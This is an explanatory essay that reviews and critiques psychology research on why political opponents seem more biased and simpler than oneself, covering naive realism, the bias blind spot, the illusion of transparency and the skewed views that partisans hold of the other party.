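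In *Political polarization*, Beattie and Beattie (2023) applied the idea to politics in five studies. If Helen assumes that Marcus knows what she knows, she can't attribute his answer to ignorance, only to poor reasoning or bias. She may then be suspicious of him from the start, instead of first telling him the facts in a friendly way.

Their first study compared what people knew with what they thought was common knowledge. It surveyed 449 people at protests in Hong Kong in 2019, only 49 of them pro-establishment, and 201 American partisans in 2022. Participants read one-sentence summaries of news stories from each side's favored media. For each story, participants could say that they hadn't heard it (or didn't believe it), that they had heard it but most other people hadn't, that mainly their own side knew it, or that almost everyone did.

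| Source of the stories | Own side had heard them | Opponents had heard them | Own side called them common knowledge | Opponents called them common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-democracy media, Hong Kong | 94% | 73% | 71% | 39% |
| Pro-establishment media, Hong Kong | 95% | 71% | 69% | 29% |
| Democratic media, United States | 71% | 49% | 27% | 25% |
| Republican media, United States | 68% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

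The Hong Kong results fit the hypothesis well, although "almost everyone knows it" was exaggerated but not baseless, since more than 70% of opponents had heard the stories. The American results are weaker, because partisans called their own side's stories common knowledge less than a third of the time and gave the more careful answer, that few people on the other side knew them, about as often.

The comparison between the last two columns is also misleading, because people who haven't heard a story can't call it common knowledge. Among Americans who had heard the Republican-media stories, Republicans called them common knowledge about 43% of the time (29.2 out of 68.2) and Democrats about 48% (18.3 out of 38). For the Democratic-media stories, Democrats called them common knowledge about 38% of the time and Republicans about 50%. Americans who knew a story often assumed that everybody did,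 but they were no more likely to assume this about their own side's news than about the other side's. In Hong Kong, the difference between the sides remains after the same correction.

Beattie and Beattie then asked whether this kind of mistake makes people harsher toward opponents, and the results are mixed. In one experiment, some participants read an invented report about a corrupt official and were told that almost nobody else had heard of it. They rated people who saw no need for more corruption investigations more coldly than a control group did, at 2.27 compared with 2.53 on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference is tiny and may have nothing to do with what participants thought others knew. Beattie and Beattie acknowledge that reading about corruption may just have made it seem more urgent.

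In another experiment, 600 partisans each gave three facts that supported their position on an issue they cared about, then read notes from an interview with an opponent. Some read that the opponent knew those facts, while others read notes that did not mention them. The two groups rated the opponent almost identically (4.53 and 4.48 on a ten-point scale). If people excuse ignorance once they are aware of it, the opponent who lacked the facts should have got a friendlier rating.

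People did judge ignorant opponents less harshly when they rated them separately from knowledgeable ones. In a study of 152 partisans, participants rated everyone who disagreed with them, then opponents who knew the facts and opponents who didn't. On an eleven-point scale where higher numbers are harsher, participants gave opponents in general about 7.5, knowledgeable ones 7.9 and ignorant ones 5.7. Beattie and Beattie infer that people normally picture an opponent who knows what they know. That may be so, but on a familiar issue most opponents may really know the facts, in which case the first rating would involve no mistake. Asking for separate ratings also suggests to participants that the distinction ought to matter.

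In the last experiment, all 200 participants read about an opponent called Jessica who didn't know the facts they knew. Some also read an explanation that disagreements can come from differences in knowledge as well as values. Those who did liked Jessica more than the others did (5.22 against 4.40 on a ten-point scale). Telling people what an opponent doesn't know may therefore soften their judgment only if they are also told why it matters, although participants may also have guessed what response the researchers wanted. Beattie and Beattie did not register any of these studies in advance.

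### Stupid more than evil

The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. In *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, Rachel Hartman, Neil Hester and Kurt Gray tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated each side on six negative descriptions of its thinking, such as "illogical", and six of its morals, such as "have bad intentions".

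Both sides rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, with averages of 4.4 and 3.7 in the first study. The gap was about a point when people in North Carolina explained the other side's votes on six state constitutional amendments, and 0.4 points in a nationally representative sample. Participants in the national sample rated their own party about 2 on both traits. Another study found that people correctly guess that each party thinks the other is more stupid than evil, but overestimate how badly the parties think of each other.

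Hartman's group had predicted this partly from naive realism. If people think the truth is there for anyone to see, they will conclude that those who miss it have failed to understand something. The group also drew on research suggesting that people believe others, even those they dislike, are good deep down. That reluctance to call anyone immoral probably explains some of the gap between the unintelligence and immorality ratings, since participants in the first two studies also rated *their own side* as more unintelligent than immoral, though the gap was larger for opponents.

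The result fits naive realism but doesn't show which of Helen's explanations people prefer. The six descriptions of poor thinking included "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with", which apply to a clever ideologue as well as to a slow thinker. None described someone who simply hadn't heard the relevant facts. The wording of the comparison also matters. Hartman's group cite a Pew poll in which 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, but only 36% called them more unintelligent. The difference among Democrats was in the same direction but smaller.

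### How much of the chain has direct support?

Most of this research records what people believe about themselves and their opponents, while naive realism is a theory about how they infer one belief from another. *Extremism, Power, and the Imagined Basis of Social Conflict* calls this process an "inferential path". Surveys can show what partisans believe without showing how they came to believe it. Helen might infer that Marcus is an ideologue because he disagrees with her, then expect him to be conservative about everything. Or she might start with a stereotype of conservatives as all thinking alike, then infer that ideology must be behind his answer. She would give the same ratings in either case. Robinson and colleagues say their findings are consistent with the theory but "do not demand it".

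The link from disagreeing with people to thinking they are biased has the most direct support. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* describes research in which Ross had students read questionnaires that other students had filled in. They attributed the views of peers who agreed with them to reason, and the views of peers who disagreed to sources of error. Because the students judged particular people whose answers they had seen, we can compare how they judged those who agreed and those who didn't. To test the next link, a researcher could persuade some participants that an opponent's view came from ideology and others that it came from missing information, then ask both groups to guess the opponent's views on unrelated issues.

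The evidence fits the second tenet less well. In the affirmative action experiments, 74% of the students supported the graduate's plan, but supporters guessed that only 46% of students would. People who expect reasonable others to agree with them should not underestimate support for their view by that much. A defender of the theory can reply that the supporters expected agreement only from reasonable students, and thought many of the others were unreasonable. That may be true, but then the tenet fits almost any guess about how many people agree, so such guesses cannot count as evidence for it.

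A better reply is that how many others people expect to agree with them depends on how familiar the dispute is. Robinson's group suggest that people overlook differences in how others interpret an issue when it is new to them, and exaggerate them after years of public argument. This would explain why people expected most others to share their view of an unknown school, while supporters of affirmative action thought they were in a minority. Robinson's group also suspect that people often don't think about how others interpret an issue until somebody asks. If so, some of the beliefs in these studies may have formed while participants filled in the questionnaire.

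Naive realism also has trouble explaining what people believe about their allies. If disagreement makes Helen suspect bias, she has no reason to suspect the plan's other supporters, who agree with her. Yet the students in the Howard Beach study thought ideology had influenced others on their side much more than it had influenced them. Perhaps Helen would trust a fellow supporter whose answers she had read, as Ross's students did, and distrust supporters only as a group. But to explain why she thinks even her allies see the question in black and white, we need to know why she is aware of her own doubts but not theirs.

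## Why are a person's own doubts easier to see than an opponent's?

People are aware of their own doubts whether or not they mention them, but they learn of other people's doubts mostly from what those people say and do. Pronin (2008) notes in *How we see ourselves and how we see others* that we are immersed in our own thoughts and feelings but experience other people mainly through what we can observe from outside.

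Marcus might have come to reject the graduate's offer in the following way. At first he is inclined to accept it, because the money would pay for 100 students who might otherwise never come. Then he imagines telling an equally poor white applicant that these places aren't open to her. He suspects he would object less to places reserved for children from farming towns, and this makes him uneasy. He also wonders whether a five-year limit would make the plan tolerable, and never settles the question. After a week he decides against the plan, and at a meeting he says it is unfair to set places aside by race.

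At the meeting, Helen hears one sentence from Marcus. She doesn't know that he nearly said yes, because he had changed his mind before he spoke, and she doesn't know about the five-year limit, because nobody asked. She can miss all this even if Marcus is hiding nothing, because a verdict is much shorter than the thinking that led to it. Helen reached her "yes" after a similar week of thinking, and it sounds just as simple to him.

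Marcus's friends may also have swayed him without his noticing, in which case he can't remember it. Nearly all of them dislike racial preferences, and he might have supported the plan if they had liked it. Helen might guess at their influence if she knows who his friends are. So Marcus knows more than Helen about his doubts, but he doesn't necessarily know more about what decided his view.

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross likewise accept that people can accurately report what they were thinking, but argue that the processes behind a judgment are often hidden from the person who makes it. Helen therefore has good evidence that she has doubts, but much weaker evidence that ideology didn't produce her view. Most of the research is about people's evidence for what produced their views.

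### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people's judgments more readily than in one's own. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight common biases, such as interpreting new information to fit existing beliefs. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might have good grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but they still rated themselves as less susceptible (5.05 versus 5.85). Travelers at San Francisco's airport also rated themselves as less biased than the other people flying that day.

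Most students in one study did not admit to a bias they had just shown, even after researchers told them about it. Of 91 students who rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than the average student. The researchers then told them that 70–80% of people do this and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Only 24% of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably, while 13% thought they had been too modest.

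Pronin, Gilovich and Ross explain the blind spot partly by the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. If someone asks Helen whether ideology biased her, she searches her thoughts for signs of it. Bias mostly works outside awareness, so she finds only the reasons she considered and a memory of trying to be fair, and concludes that she wasn't biased. She can't search Marcus's thoughts, so she relies on general ideas about what biases people, and notices that his answer matches his friends' politics. If he tells her that he looked for bias in himself and found none, she gives his report less weight than she gives her own. The researchers call this misplaced faith in looking inward the introspection illusion.

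If the theory is right, people should not claim to be less prone than others to failings they can feel in themselves. The students who compared themselves with classmates also rated themselves and their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They saw themselves as slightly more prone to these (5.68) than their classmates (5.05), though the difference could be due to chance.

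People can also feel their own doubts. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people are likely to overestimate how unusual they are in having private experiences they seldom discuss, such as self-doubt and envy of friends. If political doubts work the same way, Helen may think she has more of them than other people do, for much the same reason that a nervous speaker thinks everybody else is calm. This mistake usually makes people feel worse about themselves, but in politics it would make them feel better, because having doubts can seem thoughtful.

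A wish to look good could also explain some of these results. In the airport survey, people claimed an advantage of 0.53 points on biases that are hard to notice in oneself and almost none (0.04) on biases that are easy to notice. But the hard-to-notice biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones. When the researchers sorted the same biases by how badly they reflect on a person, the gap between the two groups was slightly larger (0.61 versus −0.05). The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

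In an experiment Pronin describes in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009), researchers persuaded some students that buying an iPod music player because other people had one was good, since it gave people a shared experience. They persuaded other students that it was bad. Both groups thought that other people had influenced their own purchase less than their classmates' purchases. The students who thought such influence was good had no obvious reason to deny it, so a wish to flatter themselves is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

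### What people look at when they judge bias

Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested the theory more directly in 2007. Students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, and the researchers told them all they had done badly. Each student then thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and judged whether the low score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard a recording of the student's thoughts.

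The students judged themselves less biased than the observers judged them to be. Observers saw more bias in students who were harsher about the test (a correlation of 0.48), but the students' judgments of their own bias were only weakly related to how harsh they had been (0.17). In a similar experiment, in which people rated their own traits, the corresponding correlations were 0.34 and 0.09. The first experiment had only 27 test-takers and the second had only 32 people rating themselves, so these contrasts are suggestive at best.

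Hearing the recordings did not change how much bias observers saw, although most of them thought the recordings were genuine. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had shown any awareness that they might be biased. If people's thoughts don't reveal their bias, the observers were right to give the recordings little weight, and the test-takers were wrong to trust the same sort of evidence about themselves.

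In another 2007 experiment, students in northern California read about proposals with no obvious political slant, such as raising the maximum cargo size at the Port of Los Angeles, that researchers had randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. The students listed their thoughts and said how they would vote. Party labels strongly influenced the votes, but the students saw less of that influence in their own votes than observers did after reading the students' thoughts. Students who had consciously considered their party's position admitted more influence than those who hadn't, but whether a student had listed such thoughts made no difference to the observers' judgments.

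So if Marcus described his week of deliberation to Helen, she might still think him biased, and she might be right, but she could learn that he had been torn. These experiments measured only beliefs about bias. To learn how much of the asymmetry unequal access explains, researchers would also need to ask observers how many doubts they thought the voter had, with and without a list of the voter's thoughts.

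Other experiments changed what people found when they looked inward, or how much they trusted it. Pronin's chapter describes one in which students at a selective American university read about a plan to cut the admissions scores of applicants from the Northeast by 20%. The plan irritated students from the Northeast, who took their irritation as a sign that they might be biased. The researchers had printed the materials on purple paper, and told some students that the color annoyed people. Northeasterners who could blame the paper rated themselves as less biased than those who couldn't. The result was only just statistically significant, but the design is good because the researchers varied only the explanation for the feeling. The result also makes it more plausible that Helen treats her feeling of doubt as a sign that she is objective, though the experiment didn't test that.

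Pronin and Kugler also had some students read an article about unconscious influences on behavior and the limits of introspection. Afterwards, these students did not rate themselves as less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article did. This supports the idea that trust in introspection helps produce the blind spot. However, the article may also have made it awkward for students to claim to be exceptions, even though they believed the ratings were for a separate study.

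### Thinking we know others better than they know us

If Helen thinks her private thoughts reveal who she is, while other people's behavior reveals who they are, she will tend to think she understands others better than they understand her. *You don't know me, but I know you* (Pronin, Kruger and colleagues, 2001) called this the illusion of asymmetric insight and reported six studies of it. In one, college roommates generally thought they knew their roommate better than their roommate knew them, which can't be true of both people in a pair. The gap was larger for hidden characteristics, such as motives, than for visible ones, such as messiness.

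In another of the studies, people completed the sentence "I am most like myself when I...", or a matching sentence about a friend. They described moments of private thought or feeling 72% of the time for themselves and 28% of the time for the friend. Someone who says a friend is most himself at a dinner party, for example, is probably judging from the occasions when they meet.

The last study found that people hold the same belief about groups. They think their own group understands relevant out-groups better than those groups understand it. In a political dispute, this would make opponents' doubts harder to discover. If Helen thinks she already understands the plan's opponents, she has little reason to ask what worries them, and if Marcus tells her he is torn, she may trust her own idea of what he thinks over what he says.

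In *Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight*, the philosophers Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept that the experiments document the illusion well, but argue that existing accounts either get the direction of explanation wrong or don't fit the detailed results. The illusion may therefore be real even if unequal access to thoughts is not its main cause.

People also know more about how their own behavior varies. The psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1972 that we see ourselves in many situations and most other people in only a few. Helen has defended the plan to one friend and criticized it to another, but she has seen Marcus only at meetings. In 1988 Sande, Goethals and Radloff reported that people were more likely to say two opposite traits both described themselves than to say both described someone else. Helen, for example, might call herself both cautious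 and bold but call Marcus only cautious. That research was about personality rather than politics, but seeing yourself as more varied than other people is very similar to seeing your position as more nuanced than your opponent's.

### Does intelligence or reflection help?

The bias blind spot has replicated well. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of preregistered experiments from 2021 that reproduced the 2002 results. In the paper's own two experiments, with 1,057 Canadians and Americans, people rated themselves as less biased than the average survey respondent on every bias tested. The overall gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

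Intelligence does not seem to reduce the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people who did better on several measures of ability and reflection had slightly larger blind spots. In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found no relationship with self-reported scores on a verbal admissions test, and slightly smaller blind spots among people with higher math scores. Mandel's group tested ability directly instead of relying on remembered scores, and abler people had larger blind spots in both experiments (a correlation of 0.20 each time). So did people who said they were willing to consider evidence against their beliefs (0.16 and 0.19). These relationships are weak, but they give no reason to think that intelligence or open-mindedness protects people from the blind spot.

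The second experiment measured six biases to test whether abler people are right that they are less biased. People with higher ability scores showed less bias on three of the six, but this did not account for their larger blind spots. It is also unclear whether the link with ability lies in how people rate themselves or in how they rate others. In the first experiment, abler people rated themselves as less biased than other participants rated themselves, while in the second they rated others as more biased.

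Mandel and colleagues found less support for the introspection theory. Pronin and Kugler's participants said they judged themselves by looking inward and others by considering how people generally behave. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behavior in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. The difference between the methods a person used for themselves and for others explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot. But these are people's own reports of how they reached a judgment, which are not very trustworthy if the theory is right. The experiments that compared what observers and test-takers responded to are a better test, despite their small samples.

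Mandel's group suspect that part of the blind spot comes from how researchers ask the question. Participants usually read that people tend to show a certain bias, then rate the average person. A high rating may just express agreement with that statement, which is about people in general, not them in particular. As evidence, the researchers note that participants' ratings of the average respondent varied less than their self-ratings and more often fell above the middle of the scale. But we would expect both results anyway. Everyone is rating the same average respondent, while the participants differ from one another, and if people rate others as more biased than themselves, more of those ratings will be high.

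A result from the original 2002 study supports their suspicion better. The Stanford students also rated one of their parents. They rated the parent as about as biased as themselves on seven of the eight biases, and rated themselves as more biased on the other. A statement about people in general might influence what students think of the average American without changing what they think of a parent. But this explanation works less well for the experiments on test-takers and voters, in which observers judged a particular person whose answers they had seen.

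### Why opponents look simpler than allies

Because people know their own thoughts better than anyone else's, everyone else should look simpler to them than they do to themselves, including their allies. Suppose everyone has six doubts about the graduate's plan and mentions two. Helen would count six doubts for herself and two for each other person, however they voted. This would help explain why partisans think ideology has influenced others on their own side more than it has influenced them.

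Pronin's chapter also describes a similar finding from a water shortage on a college campus. Students who showered despite the shortage thought they cared more about the campus community than other students who showered. In fact, attitudes toward the community barely differed even between those who showered and those who didn't. The students who showered judged others who did the same by their behavior, but judged themselves by how much they cared.

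One study found no such gap between people and their allies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ross, Pronin and Lin asked people to choose among five positions on American policy toward Afghanistan, from all-out war on terrorism to relying entirely on diplomacy. Half the participants rated what had influenced their own view, and the other half rated what had influenced other people with the same view. The two groups gave similar answers, saying that logic and knowledge had mattered a lot and wishful thinking and rigidity only a little.

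Two features of the study may explain the difference from the Howard Beach results. Nobody rated both themselves and their allies, so nothing prompted them to compare the two. The allies had chosen exactly the same position as the participant, whereas "liberals" in the Howard Beach study included people who disagreed with one another about the case.

Participants in the Afghanistan study thought that people with other views had relied more on bias and less on good reasons, especially people whose position they found least acceptable. Unequal access can't explain this by itself, because Helen can't see into the minds of strangers on either side. In the example above, she would count two doubts for each of them. To explain why opponents look simpler than allies, we need a reason for her to credit allies with more doubts than she hears, or opponents with fewer.

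Helen may be filling in other people's missing thoughts with her own. When another supporter says yes, she can assume that worries like hers lie behind the answer, but she has no such worries to attribute to someone who says no. This idea fits the study in which Ross had students read one another's questionnaires. The more students disagreed with a peer, the fewer good reasons they thought the peer had (a correlation of −0.58). Disagreement was much more weakly related to how much bias they saw (0.18). Disagreeing with people may therefore make us less willing to credit them with good reasons, more than it makes us suspect them of bias, though the researchers didn't ask students what they imagined their peers had been thinking.

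People also seem to extend some of the trust they have in their own experience to others who share it. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross asked white and minority students how belonging to each group affected a person's ability to reason about affirmative action. Students in both groups thought that belonging to their own group gave people more insight and biased them less than belonging to the other did. Arab and Jewish students gave similar answers about the Middle East.

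Familiarity may also matter, since most people know more allies than opponents. The ratings of parents suggest that we don't always see people as more biased than ourselves just because their thoughts are hidden from us, although affection could also explain those ratings. If familiarity matters, people with close friends on the other side should see less difference in complexity between the two camps.

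Finally, people may share more of their doubts with allies than with opponents. If Marcus mentions three of his six doubts to his friends and only one to Helen, she will think his view is simpler than they do, even if she believes everything he says.

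## Why do opponents sound simpler than they are?

After his week of thinking, Marcus could just tell his friends that the plan is unfair, or add that he nearly supported it. The longer answer is more accurate, but it may make them wonder which side he is on. If he gives the short one, his friends won't learn about his doubts, and Helen is even less likely to.

### What allies think of mixed feelings

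Siev, Philipp-Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Endorsing both sides, pleasing neither*, studied how people react to someone who voices ambivalence about a political issue. In their pilot study, described by Dolan (2024) in *New psychology research reveals the surprising cost of political ambivalence*, 77 students imagined meeting new people and wanting to be friends with them. The students thought that if a political topic came up, they would be much more likely to state a preference while granting some of the other side's arguments than to take a one-sided position.

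The researchers then tested whether mixed views really make people more likeable. They asked 618 Americans for their opinions on immigration, the death penalty or COVID-19 mask mandates, then described an invented person who broadly agreed or disagreed with them on the same issue. This person either gave a one-sided opinion or accepted some points on both sides. Both versions took the same overall position and were equally extreme, so that a mixed opinion wouldn't simply look like a weaker one.

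Participants who agreed with the person's overall position liked the ambivalent version less than the one-sided version, and thought it less warm and competent. Those who disagreed did not like the ambivalent version any better. Another experiment tested 594 people, all of whom agreed with the person's overall position. Half considered immigration from Mexico and half considered immigration from Canada, a less divisive subject. Both groups preferred the one-sided person.

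Allies who had mixed feelings themselves were more tolerant. How harshly Marcus's friends would judge him for admitting his doubts therefore depends on how many of them share those doubts, which he can't easily find out if they are all keeping quiet.

In other studies, participants' reactions depended on the kind of person they were judging. Han's *The interpersonal implications of perceiving others’ attitudinal ambivalence* (2024) reports, across nine experiments, that habitually ambivalent people seem warmer but less competent than others. Claiming to be neutral may make a worse impression. Darden School of Business' *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (2026) describes 11 studies, including one in which 600 people judged a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about increasing immigration. According to Gabrielle Adams, one of the researchers, people think someone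 neutral is about as immoral as an opponent. Marcus has reached a verdict, but a friend who hears him list his doubts could easily think he is neutral.

Geoff Durso, who worked with Siev, interprets their results more strongly. In DePaul University's *Marketing Professor's Research Leads to Surprising Conclusion about Political Conversations*, he says that nuance doesn't "even register" with opponents, who care only about the overall position. If Durso is right, Helen would think Marcus's view was simple even after hearing his doubts. But the experiments measured liking, and Helen might notice all his doubts and still dislike him for saying no. To test Durso's interpretation, researchers would need to ask opponents how many reservations they thought the person had.

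These results also don't show that people hide their doubts. A social penalty keeps people quiet only if they expect it or have learned about it from experience, and the students in the pilot study thought they would voice mixed views.

### Changes of mind that stay private

People seem to expect a penalty when they imagine telling members of their own party about a change of view. In Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues' *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (2025), some American partisans predicted how an ally would treat them if they moved away from the party's usual view on an issue. Others said how they would treat an ally who had done so. Both groups rated reactions such as excluding, ignoring and criticizing the person from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

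| How the person's view had changed | Participants | Rejection people expected | Rejection allies reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined switch to the other party's view | 500 | 3.95 | 2.59 |
| Slight weakening, which researchers made up | 278 | 3.14 | 2.02 |
| Real weakening after writing an essay for the other side | 494 | 3.61 | 2.74 |
| Real change of mind in the past year | 620 | 3.61 | 2.36 |

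The study with 278 people is the most informative because it compared each prediction with a particular person's reaction. Pairs of strangers from the same party chatted online for five minutes. The researchers then told one member of each pair that the other now agreed slightly less with the party's view of abortion, immigration or gun control. Of the 139 people who predicted their partner's reaction, 110 expected a harsher one than the partner reported. About 19% thought their partner would ask to do a paid task with somebody else, but only 8% of the partners did. People may want to sound tolerant in a questionnaire, but here they had some reason to choose the partner they preferred, although the bonus for the task was only ten cents.

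Spelman and colleagues think people are afraid of seeming disloyal. In the last study in the table, some participants listed things they had done for their party before making predictions, and others listed things they had done against it. Those who recalled loyal acts expected less rejection (3.33 compared with 3.87), though still more than allies reported. Everyone who made predictions did one of these exercises, so we can't tell whether remembering loyal acts reassured people or remembering disloyal ones worried them.

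The evidence that such fears keep people quiet is weaker. Among 131 partisans who had recently changed their minds, those who expected more rejection were somewhat more likely to say they had been holding back (a correlation of about 0.22). In another study, people imagined changing their minds either about a partisan issue or about something like how many days a week the post office should deliver mail. On a seven-point scale, they rated how likely they would be to keep quiet at 4.7 for the partisan issues and 3.8 for the others. In both studies, the researchers relied on people's reports or predictions of their own silence and didn't observe it.

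Siev's students seem to have been too hopeful about how others would receive mixed views, while Spelman's participants were too pessimistic about how allies would receive a change of mind. These findings need not conflict, because the students were imagining new acquaintances, whose politics they might not know, and Spelman's participants were imagining a member of their own party who had learned that they were drifting away from it. In both cases, people lost some goodwill by dissenting. Spelman's participants expected an ally to rate them about −1.1 after they switched sides on a partisan issue, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 was neutral, but allies gave −0.3.

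Nearly all of these allies were strangers. An old friend might be more forgiving of a change of mind, or might take it more personally, and losing a friend matters more than losing a stranger's good opinion online. *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* (Gelfand, 2024) describes related research in which Americans valued open-mindedness until their own allies started listening to the other side.

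If people who soften their views keep quiet about it, those who haven't softened will do more of the talking. Helen could then listen to everything the plan's opponents say to one another and still conclude that they all agree. Spelman's group suggest that this silence leads to more silence, because members are more nervous about dissenting when their party seems united. The silence would also mislead members about their own side.

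### Doubts that speakers think they have shown

Marcus may also leave out his doubts because he thinks people can already tell he has them. Psychologists call this the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what we think or feel. *The illusion of transparency* (1998) reported that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. It suggests that people start from their own experience when they imagine someone else's perspective, and don't adjust enough for the other person not sharing it. Marcus's hesitation is so vivid to him that he thinks it must show in his voice.

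Like liars, people who want to be understood overestimate how easily others can read them. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found that experienced negotiators who were trying to convey some of their preferences overestimated how well their partners could discern those preferences. A further study ruled out that the negotiators were simply projecting their own knowledge onto their partners.

The mistake also occurs with single sentences. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. The speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. People who overheard the sentences and knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker was doing, so knowing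 the meaning was not enough to produce the error. Something about being the speaker seems to matter.

Speakers made the error more often when a sentence's grammar was ambiguous than when a single word was. Henly's explanation is that speakers knew their intonation couldn't settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, but thought it could settle the grammar. People often rely on intonation to express political reservations too. When Marcus says, "I can't support *this* plan," he may mean that he could support a similar one with a time limit. Helen may hear only that he can't support the plan, and if the student newspaper quotes him, the emphasis will probably disappear.

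None of these experiments was about politics, and a political argument gives people more chances to ask what someone means. But Helen will ask only if she suspects she has missed something, and Marcus has no reason to explain a reservation he thinks he has already expressed. He may conclude that she heard it and ignored it, which would make her seem like the dogmatic one.

### The opponents we hear from most

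Even if everyone spoke candidly, the people who say most about politics would be a poor guide to the rest. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization*, argue that when Americans think about the other party, they picture people who are strongly ideological and eager to talk about politics. In summer 2019, the researchers asked 550 people to describe the typical Democrat and the typical Republican, then compared the answers with how partisans in the survey described themselves.

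| Description | People who said it fit the typical opponent | Partisans who said it fit themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat or conservative Republican | 69% | 38% |
| Moderate | 22% | 51% |
| Frequently talks about politics | 64% | 27% |
| Rarely talks about politics | 5% | 23% |
| Both ideological and frequently talks about politics | 49% | 14% |

Druckman and colleagues treat the two columns as estimates and true values, and conclude that people overestimate the share of talkative ideologues by a factor of 3.5. But participants were describing one typical person, not estimating percentages. Someone who knew exactly how partisans describe themselves should have called the typical opponent a moderate, because that is the most common answer. So the 69% is the share of participants who gave the wrong answer about the typical opponent's ideology, not their estimate of how many ideologues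 the other party had.

The column on the right also relies on self-reports. Partisans may call themselves moderate as readily as the Howard Beach students played down ideology's influence on them. If so, the common picture of the typical opponent may be less mistaken than it looks.

Another part of the survey avoids this problem. The researchers asked other participants how they felt about members of each party, but varied the description. On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), people gave 32 to opponents who were ideological and often talked about politics, 47 to moderates who talked about it occasionally, and 56 to moderates who rarely did. On a score combining several such measures, people who read no description rated opponents almost as badly as people who read about talkative ideologues. This suggests that they already had someone of that kind in mind, whatever opponents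 are really like.

Learning that opponents rarely talked about politics improved people's ratings of them much more than learning that they were moderate. The same was true when people rated their own party, so many people may simply dislike political talk. These results are about dislike and ideology. The researchers didn't ask how many doubts people thought opponents had, and an ideologue who often talks about politics could still have many.

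Druckman and colleagues draw on other research to explain why people have a simplified picture of their opponents. News stories emphasize conflict and feature strongly committed activists. Most Americans avoid political discussions on social media, where much of the political content comes from people who are more engaged and more ideological than average. Journalists then use social media posts as evidence of public opinion. People who know few members of the other party have little other information about them.

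A small group can dominate what we hear. Suppose 14% of a party's members are talkative ideologues, and Helen is six times as likely to hear from any one of them as from any other member. They would then make up about half of the voices she hears, since (14 × 6) / (14 × 6 + 86) is roughly 0.49. She could listen to each voice with equal care and still get a badly distorted picture of the party.

But unrepresentative voices can't explain every mistake people make about the other party. Druckman's group cite a 2018 study by Ahler and Sood in which Democrats estimated that 44% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. Republicans estimated that 44% of Democrats belonged to a labor union, when about 11% did. It is unlikely that almost half the Republicans whom Democrats hear from are that rich. Democrats may instead think of a trait that sets Republicans apart from them,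 and then assume it is common among Republicans.

### Choosing which argument to answer

People also learn about opponents from allies who are arguing against them. These allies have to choose which arguments to repeat, and they don't always choose fairly. Suppose that Marcus has argued against the graduate's plan on the grounds that it is unfair to poor white applicants. One of Helen's friends could misrepresent the case against the plan in several ways:

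- **A straw man** is a distorted version of what an opponent said. The friend tells Helen that Marcus doesn't want minority students at the university.
- **A weak man** is a poor argument that some opponent really made, treated as if it stood for the whole side. The friend finds an alumnus who rejects the plan because he doesn't want the university to change in any way, and presents his letter as the case against it.
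- **A hollow man** is an argument that the speaker attributes to opponents although none of them made it. The friend says, "Some people think poor students don't deserve an education," but can't name anyone who thinks so.

Helen could detect the straw man by asking Marcus what he said, and the hollow man by asking who these people are. The weak man is harder to detect because the letter is real and the friend has quoted it correctly. The friend misleads her by leaving out the other side's stronger arguments. When someone answers only one argument from the other side, listeners tend to assume it is one of the best that side has.

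None of these is always unfair. A president may, by convention, leave opponents unnamed in a speech and still describe their real views accurately. Answering a bad argument is also reasonable if many people believe it, or if the person who made it is about to run a university. The argument becomes a weak man only when the speaker treats it as representative of the other side.

A commentator can mislead an audience with accurate quotations by picking the worst examples. Suppose the arguments for and against a plan are equally good on average, and a supporter reads 20 randomly chosen arguments against it and quotes the worst. On average, the quoted argument will be worse than about 95% of all the arguments against the plan. If an opponent does the same with the arguments for it, each audience will hear some of the other side's worst reasoning. Both audiences will also know their own side's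 ordinary arguments, so their own side will seem better by comparison.

The people who pass on these arguments may have a motive for picking poor ones, but the people who receive them can end up thinking their opponents' views are simpler than they are without any such motive. Helen may be willing to change her mind about the plan's opponents but have seen nothing that would make her do so.

### Few opponents and few subjects

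People usually meet opponents less often than allies, and talk with them about fewer things. Druckman's group connect this with the out-group homogeneity effect, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. People also seem to judge unfamiliar groups more extremely. In 1980 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Edward Jones had white students evaluate applicants to law school. The students rated a strong applicant higher and a weak applicant lower when they thought the applicant was Black rather than white, whereas simple dislike should have lowered both ratings.

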